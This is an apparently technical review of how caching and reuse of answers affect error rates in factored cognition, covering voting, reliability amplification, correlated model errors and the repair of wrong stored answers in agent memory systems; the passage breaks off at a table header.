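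Singh and colleagues use a judge model to extend a store of answers that people or larger models have vetted. If a new question is close to a stored one but below the similarity threshold, their system, Krites, handles it as usual. Without delaying the response, the judge checks whether the vetted answer would have been acceptable. If so, Krites stores that answer under the new wording for next time.

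In simulations, Krites increased the share of questions that received a vetted answer by up to 290% on web searches and 136% on chat prompts. The total hit rate did not change, so Krites improves the source of the answers but does not avoid any additional model calls. The simulated judge made no errors by the benchmark's own standard. Singh and colleagues separately compared a real judge, Claude Opus 4.5, with human decisions on 100 borderline pairs. The two agreed on 99, though a sample this small is compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 5%.

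Krites can exceed an error limit even with a perfect judge, because it never checks matches above the threshold. Cui and colleagues tested their own version of Krites with the benchmark labels as the judge, and it exceeded the error limit in nine of 15 combinations of stream and limit.

### Time and money saved

To measure waiting time, Cui and colleagues sent 2,000 chat prompts to a small language model on a single graphics card, slightly faster than it could answer them. Surplus answered 24% of the prompts from storage and reduced the average waiting time by 32%. vCache answered 16% and reduced it by 24%. Waiting time presumably fell by more than the share of calls avoided because each avoided call also shortens the queue for the rest. A group of human workers with a backlog might see a similar effect, but its labour costs would fall only by the cost of the work avoided.

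Storing procedures instead of answers can save more. *Agentic Plan Caching* (2025) describes a system for agents that plan before acting. After each completed task, the system extracts a plan template, which it adapts when a similar task arrives. Across five benchmarks, this reduced costs by 50% and waiting time by 27% on average, while keeping 97% of the best performance. The method resembles action replay, except that a model adjusts the plan. Average performance can't serve as a false-hit rate, however, because the model may fix an unsuitable plan or spoil a suitable one.

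*Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* reports false hits for its stored programs. Its test used 10,000 synthetic prompts with no repeats, so a cache that reuses whole answers should have had no hits. A conventional semantic cache returned stored answers anyway, because the prompts looked alike. The stored programs produced a response for over 97% of prompts when only details such as names varied, and about 2% of the hits were wrong. When the verbs also varied, the hit rate fell to 84% and the error rate rose. The method therefore works best when the wording is almost as regular as in Ought's examples with locked pointers.

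### Reuse in questions with several steps

Web searches and chat prompts are single questions, whereas factored cognition depends on chains of them. The closest measurements come from *Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, 2026), which used 18,000 questions that each require two to four facts from a knowledge base. For example, to find the country where a film's director was born, a model must first find the director and then the birthplace. Without reuse, the model makes one call per step. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered 63% of two-step questions correctly, 31% of three-step questions and 19% of four-step questions.

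Zhou and colleagues then simulated streams of 200,000 questions, some much more common than others, and changed facts in the knowledge base along the way. The last column of the table counts answers that were right when stored but that a later change made wrong.

| Method | Correct answers | Model calls per question | Outdated answers per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reuse | 37.9% | 3.26 | 0 |
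| Semantic cache modelled on vCache | 37.7% | 2.86 | 30 |
| Stored answers, never withdrawn | 53.4% | 1.45 | 1,290 |
| Stored plans, never withdrawn | 63.9% | 1.45 | 95 |
| Stored answers, tested before use and withdrawn after changes | 64.8% | 2.56 | 0 |

The semantic cache saves 12% of the calls and leaves accuracy almost unchanged. It copies the model's answers, which are wrong more than half the time. vCache limits disagreement between a stored answer and the answer the model would give now, so repeating the model's mistake doesn't count as an error.

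The other three methods improve accuracy because they store only results confirmed against the knowledge base. One confirmed answer replaces several fresh steps, each of which could have gone wrong. This supports the idea that reuse can reduce mistakes by reducing the number of fresh calls, but only where a reliable check exists. Open-ended questions usually have no knowledge base to check against.

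The two methods that never withdraw anything offer the closest to a direct comparison of answer reuse and action replay. They need the same number of model calls, but replaying stored plans gives about one-fourteenth as many outdated answers as reusing stored answers, because it looks up the facts again each time. This advantage would be smaller if people had to look up the facts, which the computer could do in this test without a model call.

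### From model calls to human calls

We can't use these hit rates to estimate how much human work factored cognition would save. The chat stream includes paraphrases that a language model wrote for the benchmark, which makes repeats more common than they would naturally be. In the web searches, which are more realistic, Cui and colleagues found that 30% of the questions had no paraphrase in the stream. Among questions with 20 or more versions, 96% could have reused an answer. Subquestions in a tree might repeat more often, because workers follow common procedures, or less often, because many concern one particular problem.

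Learning when to reuse an answer also takes more work when people write the answers. If a cache like vCache needs at least four comparisons before it uses an entry, people have to answer much the same question five times (once for the entry and once for each comparison) before the entry saves any work. Someone then has to judge whether the answers agree, and two careful people may give different answers that are both acceptable. If people disagreed as much as the judges of the film-review arguments did, it would be very hard to tell a false hit from an ordinary difference of opinion.

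On the other hand, each correct hit is worth more. Surplus has about nine correct hits for each false one on web searches and about 48 on chat prompts. If each correct hit saved a person five minutes, reuse would save time overall as long as fixing a false hit took less than about 47 minutes on web searches or four hours on chat prompts. A false answer that someone notices immediately takes far less time to fix, but one that affects a whole tree could take more.

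Ought's later tool, the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), would suit a direct comparison of people and models. Stuhlmüller, Reppert and Stebbing (2022) explain in *Factored Cognition Primer* that users write "recipes", programs that describe how to split a task. The same recipe can send its questions to a language model, to a person, or to a person who sees the model's answer as a default. ICE saves a trace of each run, in which users can inspect the inputs and outputs of every step, including the exact prompt sent to a model. The trace therefore stores model replies, but it isn't a cache, because a cache also has to search earlier replies before making a new call.

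Stuhlmüller and colleagues note that human agents are the only ones in ICE with hidden state. A model therefore can't answer from its memory of another workspace, though a single person at a Patchwork terminal could. The model may still word its reply differently each time.

The mode with a default answer suggests a cautious way to reuse human work. The system could show a person the stored answer to a similar question and let her accept or change it. She would still have to check the answer, which limits the time saved, but she could stop a false hit before anyone else relied on it. An experimenter could count how often people change the default. That count would be too low if people tend to accept whatever they are shown, so some defaults should be deliberately wrong.

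## Probability arguments about a wrong cached answer

Reuse gives workers fewer chances to make a mistake, but it spreads each mistake further. In a simple model, suppose a fresh answer has a chance ε = 0.02 of being wrong, so a worker who calculates 50 × 5019 gets it wrong one time in 50. Suppose also that fresh answers are independent, so one worker's mistake doesn't change the chance of another's. With caching, one worker answers once, with the same 2% chance of error, and every later use gets that answer. The model leaves out the separate risk of false hits.

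### Many trees that share an answer

Suppose 1,000 trees each use the answer once. Any one use has a 2% chance of being wrong under either method, so the expected number of wrong trees is 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 with or without a cache. The difference is in how the number varies. With fresh answers, it follows a binomial distribution, whose standard deviation is

`√(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 4.4`

The number of wrong trees will therefore usually be between 11 and 29. The chance that no tree is wrong is 0.98^1,000, or about one in 600 million. With a cached answer, there is a 98% chance that no tree is wrong and a 2% chance that all 1,000 are, so the standard deviation rises to 140.

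Whether this concentration matters depends on what the trees are for. If they answer 1,000 unrelated customer questions and every wrong answer does equal harm, the expected harm is the same under both methods, and the operator has little reason to prefer one. If they are safety reviews of 1,000 machines of the same model, a 2% chance that every review fails may be much worse than 20 scattered failures. However, identical errors have a single source, which can make them easier to fix.

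The risk is less concentrated if the trees rely on different entries. If 100 separate cached answers are each used by ten trees, the expected number of wrong trees is still 20, but the standard deviation is 10 × √(100 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14.

### One tree that uses an answer many times

Now take a single tree that uses the answer 50 times and fails if any use is wrong. With fresh answers, all 50 are right with probability 0.98^50 ≈ 0.36, so the tree fails with probability 0.64. With a cached answer, it fails with probability 0.02. In general, for R uses:

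`fresh: 1 − (1 − ε)^R        cached: ε`

Reuse helps most in trees with a lot of repetition. Without it, people working on a ten-word sentence, split in every possible way, would have to define individual words 13,122 times in total. At an error rate of 2%, they would make about 262 mistakes. With reuse, they define ten words, and the chance that all ten definitions are right is 82%.

Caching instead makes failure more likely in a tree that needs only one of several uses of an answer to be right. Suppose an engineer has two arguments that a bridge is safe, either of which would be enough. If each argument depends on its own fresh answer, both fail with probability 0.02² = 0.0004, or one in 2,500. If both depend on the same cached answer, they fail together one time in 50, because the second argument adds no protection against an error in that answer.

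### Voting before storing

Repetition is also a way to check an answer. If three workers answer independently and the system takes the majority, the result is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong:

`3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ = 0.001176 + 0.000008 ≈ 0.0012`

This is the worst case, because it assumes the wrong answers match. If one worker replies 250,590 and another 259,050, they don't form a majority, and the system can ask again. But if all three votes are copies of one cached answer, the probability of error stays at 0.02, because only one worker did the calculation.

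The remedy is to hold the vote first and cache the winner. The table compares four methods for the tree with 50 uses.

| Method | Human calls | Chance that at least one use is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh answer for each use | 50 | 64% |
| A vote of three for each use | 150 | 5.8% |
| One answer, cached | 1 | 2% |
| One vote of three, winner cached | 3 | 0.12% |

Voting once takes three calls in total instead of three per use, and it is the safest of the four options. The average falls to 2.04 calls if the system asks a third worker only when the first two disagree.

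The votes have to be computed independently at every level of the tree. Suppose three workers independently take on 351 × 5019, and each asks for 50 × 5019. If the cache contains the wrong product 250,590, all three receive it and vote unanimously for 1,761,309. Voting removes most of the mistakes the workers make themselves, but it can't remove a mistake they all received from the cache. If the cached product is wrong 2% of the time, the final answer is therefore wrong slightly more than 2% of the time.

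Voting on small pieces is also better than voting on finished trees. Suppose a result needs ten answers, all of them right. If three groups each produce the whole result and then vote, each group is wrong 18% of the time, and the vote is wrong up to 8.8% of the time. If three workers vote on each of the ten answers before the answers are combined, the result is wrong at most 1.2% of the time. Both methods take 30 calls.

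Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, voted at every step of a very long task. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, by making separate calls to a small language model for each move. A cache would not have helped, because the shortest solution never returns to an earlier position. For each move, MAKER collected answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and all errors fall on a single alternative, the right answer wins with probability

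`p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)`

With p = 0.98 and k = 3, the vote is wrong about once in 118,000 times and takes 3.1 calls on average. A fixed vote of three takes almost as many calls but is wrong more than 100 times as often, because it stops after three answers even if they don't all agree. The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a longer task needs few extra votes per step. The method works only if p is above one half. MAKER used a lead of three, with a model that was wrong far less often than once in 50 times, and finished without an error.

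### Reliability amplification

Votes are easy to count when a question has one right answer, as in arithmetic, but many questions in factored cognition don't. Paul Christiano's work on reliability amplification deals with this harder case. It aims to take a worker who usually behaves well and build a process that does so more reliably at a similar level of ability.

Amplification makes a group more capable but less reliable. If ten workers contribute to an answer, each fails 1% of the time, and any one failure is enough to spoil the result, the group fails almost 10% of the time. The distilled model inherits this failure rate, and ten copies of it form the next group. If every round multiplies the failure rate by ten, a failure rate that starts at one in a million approaches certainty after about six rounds. Ought also concluded that reliability has to grow along with capability.

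Christiano's proposal begins with three workers drawn independently. They discuss the problem, and each proposes an action. They then vote by marking every proposal they approve of, and the system picks at random among those with the most approvals. If all three workers are good, the result is good. If two are bad, the process probably fails, but at ε = 0.02 the chance of drawing two bad workers is only about 0.12%.

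The case that decides whether the method works is the one with a single bad worker, which occurs 5.8% of the time. Choosing a proposal at random would select the bad one a third of the time and bring the total failure rate back to about 2%. The two good workers therefore have to recognise a good proposal better than chance would. If r is the chance that the bad proposal wins when there is one bad worker, the total failure rate is about

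`0.058 × r + 0.0012`

This is 0.7% with r = 0.1 and 0.12% with r = 0, the same as for an ordinary majority vote. Ordinary triple computation is therefore the best case of reliability amplification, in which two good workers always recognise each other's answers.

Christiano gives three reasons why the general problem is harder. First, good workers may disagree. For example, workers might choose at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. If the good workers can't see that their different answers are all good, no vote can reduce the failure rate below 1%. Second, the workers' abilities have to be roughly equal, since one very clever bad worker could persuade two good ones to accept the worse of their own proposals. Third, discussion takes time, so each worker has less time for the question itself.

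Choosing a series of actions is harder still, because three workers may have three sensible plans for splitting a question, and once the group has chosen the first step of one plan, the other two workers may not know how to continue it. Christiano says the workers must build a shared record of the plan that any of them can follow. In factored cognition, the notes in a workspace could be this record. The workers would then have to vote on the notes as well as the action, because a later worker who gets the action without the reasons for it may follow it with a step from a different plan.

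These arguments all assume that failures are independent. Christiano treats a worker as a random draw that is good on every question with probability 1 − ε and bad with probability ε. Two bad draws out of three are rare only if the draws are independent. Three copies of one worker are either all good or all bad, and so are three copies of one cached answer.

### Questions that most workers get wrong

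The figure of 2% is an average, and some questions are much harder than others. Let q be the chance of error on one particular question. A majority of three is wrong with probability 3q² − 2q³, and the change compared with a single answer is

`(3q² − 2q³) − q = q(2q − 1)(1 − q)`

This is negative when q is below one half and positive when it is above. Voting therefore raises the error on any question that most workers get wrong in the same way. If q is 0.8, a vote of three raises the error to about 0.9. If the system then caches a wrong winner, every later use gets that wrong answer, whereas separate fresh answers would be right a fifth of the time.

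A few questions like this can remove most of the benefit of voting. Suppose the error rate is 80% on 1% of questions and 1.2% on the rest, which keeps the average at 2%. Voting then reduces the average to 0.94%, compared with 0.12% if every question had a 2% error rate. About 95% of the remaining errors are on the hard questions.

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) had two small language models answer 198 graduate-level science questions 64 times each. Compared with a single answer, majority voting lowered the chance of a correct result on 57% of the questions for one model and 66% for the other. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34% to 37% and from 27% to 31%, because voting helped a lot on some of the remaining questions. Agreement did not reliably show where voting was safe. In the group of questions where the first model agreed with itself most, its most common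 answer was right only 52.5% of the time. These models got about two thirds of single answers wrong, so the 57% and 66% figures are weak evidence about stronger workers, who face fewer questions where a single answer is less than 50% likely to be right. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) also found that voting helps on easy questions and is neutral or harmful on hard ones.

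The standard reply is that reliability amplification is meant to reduce failures that occur at random, whatever the question, and was never meant to solve this problem. Christiano treats the other problem separately and calls it security amplification, which means reducing the prevalence of inputs on which a worker is likely to fail. He prefers to measure this by how hard such inputs are to find rather than by how common they are, because an attacker will look for them.

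Christiano's candidate method was meta-execution, in which workers see only fragments of a question. If a worker fails whenever she reads a certain phrase, an attacker can include that phrase in a question she reads in full. If no worker reads the whole question, the attacker has to get the workers themselves to produce the phrase, and the workers can make this harder by choosing their wording partly at random. Christiano later concluded that meta-execution could not work by itself, although he still thought the basic approach plausible.

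A system with a cache faces both problems at once, although separating them makes the reasoning clearer. A wrong entry looks the same whether its author made a one-off mistake or nearly everyone would have given that answer. Reusing a cached answer also removes the randomness that this defence relies on. An attacker may know a question that fresh workers get wrong 2% of the time. If the cache happens to contain the wrong answer, she gets it every time, and she can check for it beforehand.

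### When workers make the same mistakes

The calculations for 1,000 trees and for 50 uses assumed that all errors are independent. At the other extreme, everyone gives the same wrong answers to the same questions. The purity assumption implies this, because if every worker acts identically in the same context, a fresh answer only repeats the cached one. In the next table, the average error rate stays at 2%, while the share of errors that everyone makes varies. In the middle column, everyone errs on the same 1% of questions, and on the others each worker errs independently about 1% of the time.

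| | No shared errors | Half shared | All shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 trees, fresh answers: chance that all are wrong | almost 0 | 1% | 2% |
| 1,000 trees, one cached answer: chance that all are wrong | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 50 uses in one tree, fresh answers: chance of failure | 64% | 40% | 2% |
| 50 uses in one tree, one cached answer: chance of failure | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Vote of three fresh answers: chance of error | 0.12% | 1.03% | 2% |

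As fresh answers share more errors, they behave more like copies. Caching then adds little risk, but it also loses its advantage in trees that need every use to be right, and voting stops working.

Several recent studies suggest that the errors of language models are far from independent. A vote of three fails when two voters give the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often pairs of models agreed when both were wrong, using 71 models and multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. The two models chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since a well-written wrong option attracts people too.

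Repeated answers from one model have the same problem. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two sizes of the Qwen3 model with step-by-step reasoning on and off. Each version answered every problem eight times. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match in all ten comparisons, typically by 13 percentage points. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, and the share of problems on which they were right less than half the time fell from 37% to 14%. Reasoning therefore reduces mistakes but makes disagreement among repeated answers a weaker warning of those that remain.

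MAKER's errors were also correlated, on a small scale. If they had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million moves. The number was much higher before MAKER discarded overlong and badly formatted responses, which removed some of the excess. One move still took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt for each vote in harder tasks, so that one unlucky phrasing can't mislead every voter.

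Shared errors can make a vote worse than a single answer. *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that, on questions about video clips, one model scored 78.5 with a single call and 77.4 with a vote of three runs. On the questions the model got wrong, at least two of the three runs usually contained the same misreading, such as counting one object twice because it appeared in two shots, so the vote produced the wrong answer.

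The comparison with people is less certain. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. But the human figure comes from earlier research, so the questions were probably different. Also, forecasting errors correlate partly because events are unpredictable. Two forecasters who each sensibly give an event a 70% chance are wrong by the same amount if it doesn't happen.

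If language models replace H, caching probably adds less risk, and voting probably helps less, than if errors were independent. Caching should add more risk, and voting should help more, with people of varied skill, as in Ought's experiments.

Shared errors also affect how a tree combines its answers. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, consider ten research papers that each suggest an AI system is safe. If a reader treats the papers as independent, the risk looks very low, but all ten may depend on one mistaken assumption. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods for splitting up such judgements have no satisfactory way to combine correlated answers. A shared cache adds another source of correlation, but a system can record this one by noting which trees used which entry. By contrast, nobody has a complete list of the errors that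 two models share because of their training.

### When a check is worth its cost

A cached answer can justify a check that would be wasteful for an answer used only once. Let R be the number of times the system will use the answer, L the loss from each wrong use, d the share of errors that the check catches, and C the cost of the check. Without a check, the expected loss is εRL. A check costs C and leaves a loss of ε(1 − d)RL. It is worth its cost if it removes more than it adds:

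`ε × d × R × L > C`

Suppose a check takes 5 minutes and catches 80% of errors, and each wrong use wastes an hour. With ε = 0.02, the check saves 0.02 × 0.8 × 60 = 0.96 minutes per use, so it is worthwhile only for an answer that the system will use at least six times. The formula leaves out the time spent redoing rejected answers. If redoing one takes 5 minutes and the check also rejects 5% of right answers, redoing adds about 20 seconds per check, and six uses are still enough.

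After the first check, about 0.4% of the accepted answers are wrong, so a second check of the same quality is worthwhile only if the system uses the answer about 26 times or more. This assumes that the second checker catches 80% of the errors the first one missed. If both miss the same errors, the second check is useless however often the system uses the answer.

A vote can be treated as a check in the same way. If each call takes 5 minutes and the system asks a third worker only when the first two disagree, a vote takes an average of 5.2 more minutes of work than a single answer. If the workers' errors are independent, the vote catches 94% of them and is justified once the answer is used five times. If half the errors are shared, it catches about 48%, and the answer must be used nine times. If all the errors are shared, no number of uses can justify a vote, and the system needs a different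 kind of check, such as having a computer do the multiplication.

The rule treats 1,000 wrong uses as 1,000 times as bad as one. In the safety reviews, a shared failure would be worse than that, so L should be higher for answers that many trees use. L should be lower if the system can repair earlier uses after someone finds an error.

An operator seldom knows R in advance, because many answers are never used again. One solution is to delay the check until the expected time lost by not checking roughly equals the time a check takes. In the example, this happens after five uses, when the expected loss is 4.8 minutes. If the answer is never used a sixth time, leaving it unchecked was the right decision. If it is, the operator checks it before the sixth use, and the total expected loss from waiting and then checking is 9.8 minutes, less than twice the time a check at the start would have taken.

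## Finding and correcting wrong cached answers

If a check finds an error in a stored answer just before its sixth use, the first five uses have already gone into other answers. Deleting the entry protects the sixth use but doesn't change those answers or anything built on them.

### One wrong product in three trees

Suppose the cache contains 250,590 as the answer to 50 × 5019, when the correct answer is 250,950. Three trees have used the wrong answer, directly or indirectly.

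| Question | Stored answer it used | Its answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is 351 × 5019? | 50 × 5019 | 1,761,309 | 1,761,669 |
| What is 702 × 5019? | 351 × 5019, then doubled | 3,522,618 | 3,523,338 |
| Is 50 × 5019 more than 200,000? | 50 × 5019 | Yes | Yes |

If someone deletes the entry for 50 × 5019, the next person who needs the product works it out again. But anyone who asks for 351 × 5019 still gets the wrong answer, 1,761,309, because it has its own entry. The error in 702 × 5019 is harder to trace, since nobody in that tree asked for 50 × 5019. The third answer happens to be right, but nobody can be sure of that without rechecking it.

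To find the affected workspaces and redo only those, the system has to record:

- which stored answers each workspace used, and which version of each
- which workspaces used each stored answer, so that it can follow the links in the other direction
- when each answer became visible in a workspace, because the actions before that point can stay
- who received the final answers, since somebody may already have acted on 3,522,618

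The three trees originally took seven, four and two human actions, 13 in total. To repair them, a person first gives the right product, which is one action. The first tree then takes three more, to ask for the new sum, work it out and reply at the top. The second also takes three, to ask for the new doubling, do it and reply. The third takes one, in which a person reads the corrected product and replies "Yes" again. That makes eight actions, five fewer than clearing the cache and starting over. The saving is larger when most of the stored work is unrelated to the error. In the 20-word sentence, for example, a wrong meaning for the first word affects only 20 of the 210 phrases.

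Locked pointers reduce the repair work further. In Patchwork's version of the first tree, H passes on both products without reading them, so her request for the sum remains valid. Once the wrong product is corrected, people have to repeat only the two replies that follow.

A cache of single actions is easier to repair than a cache of finished answers. The reply 1,761,309 to "What is 1,505,700 + 250,590 + 5019?" is correct, so it can stay in the cache. Only the reply to 50 × 5019 is wrong. Once somebody replaces it, the system can rerun all three trees and replay every action whose context is unchanged. A person has to redo the other seven actions because their contexts now contain different numbers. The repair takes the same eight human actions, and the system needs no record of dependencies. However, it has to rerun every tree that might be affected, which can take a long time even without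 human work.

### Correction in dwimmer and in Ought's designs

Christiano's *dwimmer*, a rough prototype that answers questions by applying stored rules for what to do next, includes an early design for correction. The program numbers the steps of a run. If the user types "correct 7", it removes the rule that produced input 7 and prompts her for a new command. With "replace 6", she can substitute a new output for the sixth one, and the program discards all later inputs and outputs. This is safe within a single run because no later step can still depend on the old output, but it also discards later steps that never depended on it.

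Users of dwimmer can also send a follow-up question, such as "how reliable is that answer?", to whatever produced an answer. Repeating a question rarely helps, because the same message to the same recipient generally gets the same response. The program has no command for finding other questions that already relied on a faulty rule.

Ought's taxonomy also includes persistence, in which a workspace stays open after someone has replied. A question can start with the answer "I don't know", and workers improve that answer in small steps, or pass if they see nothing to improve. When a worker changes a reply, the system copies the new reply to the parent workspace and marks the parent as stale, meaning that its inputs have changed since someone last worked on it. When a worker edits a subquestion, the system marks that subquestion's workspace as stale too.

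In the example, correcting the product makes the workspace for 351 × 5019 stale. Once someone updates it, the workspace for 702 × 5019 becomes stale. The third tree also becomes stale, but a worker confirms the answer "Yes", so nothing that depends on that answer needs rechecking.

With persistence, workers no longer each wait for a particular answer, so an algorithm has to choose which workspace to work on next. Ought thought that going through all workspaces repeatedly might be enough to reach good answers eventually, but that the order could matter a lot for efficiency. If a workspace uses two stale answers and someone updates it after the first is corrected, it has to be updated again after the second, so starting with the lowest-level answers saves work. Ought describes a tree, in which every workspace has one parent. In a shared cache, an answer can have hundreds of parents, and one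 correction can make all of them stale at once.

Ought put edits and persistence in the first stage of its proposed practical system because it had found recursive question-answering difficult without them. In the second stage, the system would track which work depends on outside information, so that it could mark only the affected workspaces as stale when a user sent a new message.

The third stage was reflection, which lets a worker turn the whole tree into a data structure behind a pointer and ask questions about it. Stale marks help only after someone notices an error, whereas reflection could help people notice one. A worker might ask whether two parts of the tree gave different answers to the same question, which nobody could see from a single workspace. But the workers who examine the tree also see only small pieces of it. Ought worried that a system might need reflection before it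 was good enough at factored reasoning to make reflection work.

Patchwork's weaker form of reflection doesn't show which pointers people opened, so workers can't tell whether someone read a wrong number or only passed it on. To be safe, a worker correcting the error would have to assume that everyone who received the number read it.

Questions in Patchwork can't be edited, and neither can the data behind its pointers. If a worker asks a badly worded question that sets off a large tree of subquestions, her successor has to ask a new one. Ought suggested including the old work in the new question, roughly as "What is the answer to $q2, given that we asked $q1 and got computation $c1?". Whoever answered $q2 could open the old tree and reuse the good parts. This preserves a full history, but people have to search for reusable work that an edit would have left in place. Ought left the problem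 open and said it should reconsider real edits if simulating them this way didn't work well.

### Truth maintenance and self-adjusting computation

Computer scientists studied how to withdraw conclusions long before Ought's prototypes. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, describe their agent memory system as a descendant of truth maintenance systems. In Jon Doyle's 1979 version, a program records a justification for each belief, listing the other beliefs it rests on, and labels the belief "in" or "out". When a justification loses its support, the program relabels the beliefs that depend on it, then the beliefs that depend on those, and so on.

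A belief can have more than one justification. Suppose somebody has also argued that 50 × 5019 must exceed 200,000 because 40 × 5019 is already 200,760. If the program withdraws the wrong product, it keeps "Yes" because the second argument still supports it, and nobody has to look at it. The program withdraws the answers to the other two questions. The work of retraction grows with the number of beliefs the program can reach from the one it withdrew, regardless of how many others it stores.

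Johan de Kleer's assumption-based version of 1986 does more work in advance. According to *MemShift* (2026), it labels each belief with the sets of assumptions that support it. The answer "Yes" would have two sets, one with the wrong product and one with 40 × 5019. The answer to 702 × 5019 would have a single set that includes the wrong product, even though no question in its tree asked for that product. To withdraw an assumption, the program ignores every set that contains it and keeps any belief that still has a set left. The program doesn't have to follow a chain of links, but it must constantly maintain the labels, which can become very large. With 20 assumptions there are over a million possible sets, although a label needs to list only the smallest sets that support the belief.

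Truth maintenance finds answers that have lost their support but doesn't replace them. Self-adjusting computation finds outdated results and recomputes them. The program records which data each step reads. When data changes, it reruns the steps that read it, then any steps that read their changed results, and stops wherever a result is unchanged. Ought thought that persistent workspaces, combined with rerunning the system after each outside event, might be a version of this method.

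Stopping early matters more with human workers because each rerun step takes up their time. If a hundred answers rest on the "Yes" in the third tree, truth maintenance without the second argument withdraws all of them, while with self-adjusting computation one person confirms the "Yes" and the hundred are left alone. This requires a complete record of what each step read. *MemShift* notes that such a record can still differ from what a conclusion depended on. A worker may open a pointer and ignore what she finds, and a later correction then makes somebody redo her work unnecessarily.

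### How agents copy their own mistakes

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured how errors spread in three language-model agents that store their past work. One answers questions about health records by writing code, one plans a car's path and one identifies attacks on a network. Before each task, the agent retrieves records of similar tasks and uses them as examples. The researchers varied which new results entered the memory, and the table gives the share of tasks each agent completed correctly.

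| What enters the memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every result | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Results that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Results that match the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| The same, with unhelpful records deleted later | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |

The agents performed worse when they stored every result than when they stored nothing new. They tended to give similar outputs to similar tasks, so they also copied mistakes and stored the copies as further examples. To isolate this effect in the driving agent, the researchers let it retrieve the same records but replaced the stored outputs with correct ones. Performance improved at once, and when the memory accepted every result, the gap between the corrected and uncorrected versions widened as the run continued.

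The rule in the last row deletes a record if it has been used often enough and the tasks that used it went badly on average. Deletion helped all three agents only with the strict judge, which simulated a human reviewer by using known answers that a real system wouldn't have for new questions. When a language model judged the outcomes, the rule raised success on health records slightly, from 31.4% to 32.0%, but reduced it on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1% and on driving from 37.0% to 34.0%. These agents could also depart from a bad example, whereas a cache returns a stored wrong answer every time the question comes up.

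A single bad record can make every attempt fail. In an example from *Hippo* (2026), an agent had to list the software projects with more than 100 stars to which a user had contributed. There were none, and the agent stored a lesson that included the advice to answer "N/A" in such cases. The agent retrieved this lesson in three related tasks and answered "N/A" in all 24 attempts, although there were projects to list each time. A later version stored instructions for looking up the star counts, and all 24 attempts succeeded. The developers changed two things between versions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

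Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) point out in *More Memory, Worse Agents* that a mistaken rule can still affect an agent after the rule is deleted. The agent follows the rule in a task, stores a record of what it did and later derives a new rule from that record. Deleting the first rule doesn't remove the record or the second rule. The second rule resembles the surviving entry for 351 × 5019, except that its wording may differ from the first rule's. In most of the six settings they examined, rules with a suspect ancestor were more likely to be suspect themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. They call this only an association, because they lacked group sizes and couldn't rule out other explanations, such as harder tasks.

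Their remedy, Anti-Persistence, keeps the records but discards every rule after one use. In four comparisons, this produced success rates 3 to 28 percentage points higher than storing the rules did. In a separate test with 30 tasks, an agent succeeded 23% of the time without stored skills, 40% with correct ones and 20% with wrong ones. It completed about one fewer task with wrong skills than with none, but about five more with correct skills, a gain that discarding everything would also give up.

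Filtering lessons before storage keeps out wrong ones but also discards some right ones. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) measured both effects in a pool where 80% of the lessons were right. One check rejected 60% of the wrong lessons and another rejected 68%. Storing only the lessons that passed both excluded 88% of the wrong ones, about what one would expect if the checks made independent mistakes, but it also excluded 18% of the right ones. For every 100 right lessons and 25 wrong ones, 82 right and 3 wrong would enter the memory.

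Correcting a wrong record that is already in use seems better than removing it. *StateWise* (2026) compared correct, corrupted and missing memory in 150 cases. Removing a corrupted record reduced harm but left the agent without information it needed for the task. *Beyond Self-Reflection* also found that correcting a wrong lesson worked better than removing it, though in cases selected because the lesson was wrong. *After the Fix* (2026) also tested agents without memory. On 22 tasks, the agent succeeded without memory, failed with a faulty record and succeeded again with the corrected one, so the correction helped there only by undoing harm the memory had caused.

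### Withdrawing what depends on an error

Ordinary memory systems do little about answers derived from a wrong record. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested six such systems by deleting or correcting source records, or by changing the tools that the records described. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items stayed available, and more than 92% of the agents' later actions still used invalid information.

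Their own method first withdraws all affected items, so that nobody uses them in the meantime, and then rebuilds those worth rebuilding. It made 91% to 94% as many successful repairs as an attempt to rebuild everything, at 57% to 76% of the cost. But even the full attempt restored less than half of the items it might have repaired, and only 5.5% in one set of deletions, because many items couldn't be rebuilt without the deleted source. A correction leaves a replacement to build on, which is another reason to prefer it to deletion. All these results assume a complete record of dependencies.

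*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit of such a record. In the main test, an agent has to publish items such as software libraries, and its memory contains the results of earlier safety checks. A library may use a model signed with a key. If the key's owner revokes it, the library is no longer safe, but the notice mentions only the key. The paper's system, Tether, stores what each result depended on and withdraws the result if any of those things fails. The last column of the table covers only items that were unsafe because of something they depended on.

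| Method | Checks per item | Unsafe items published |
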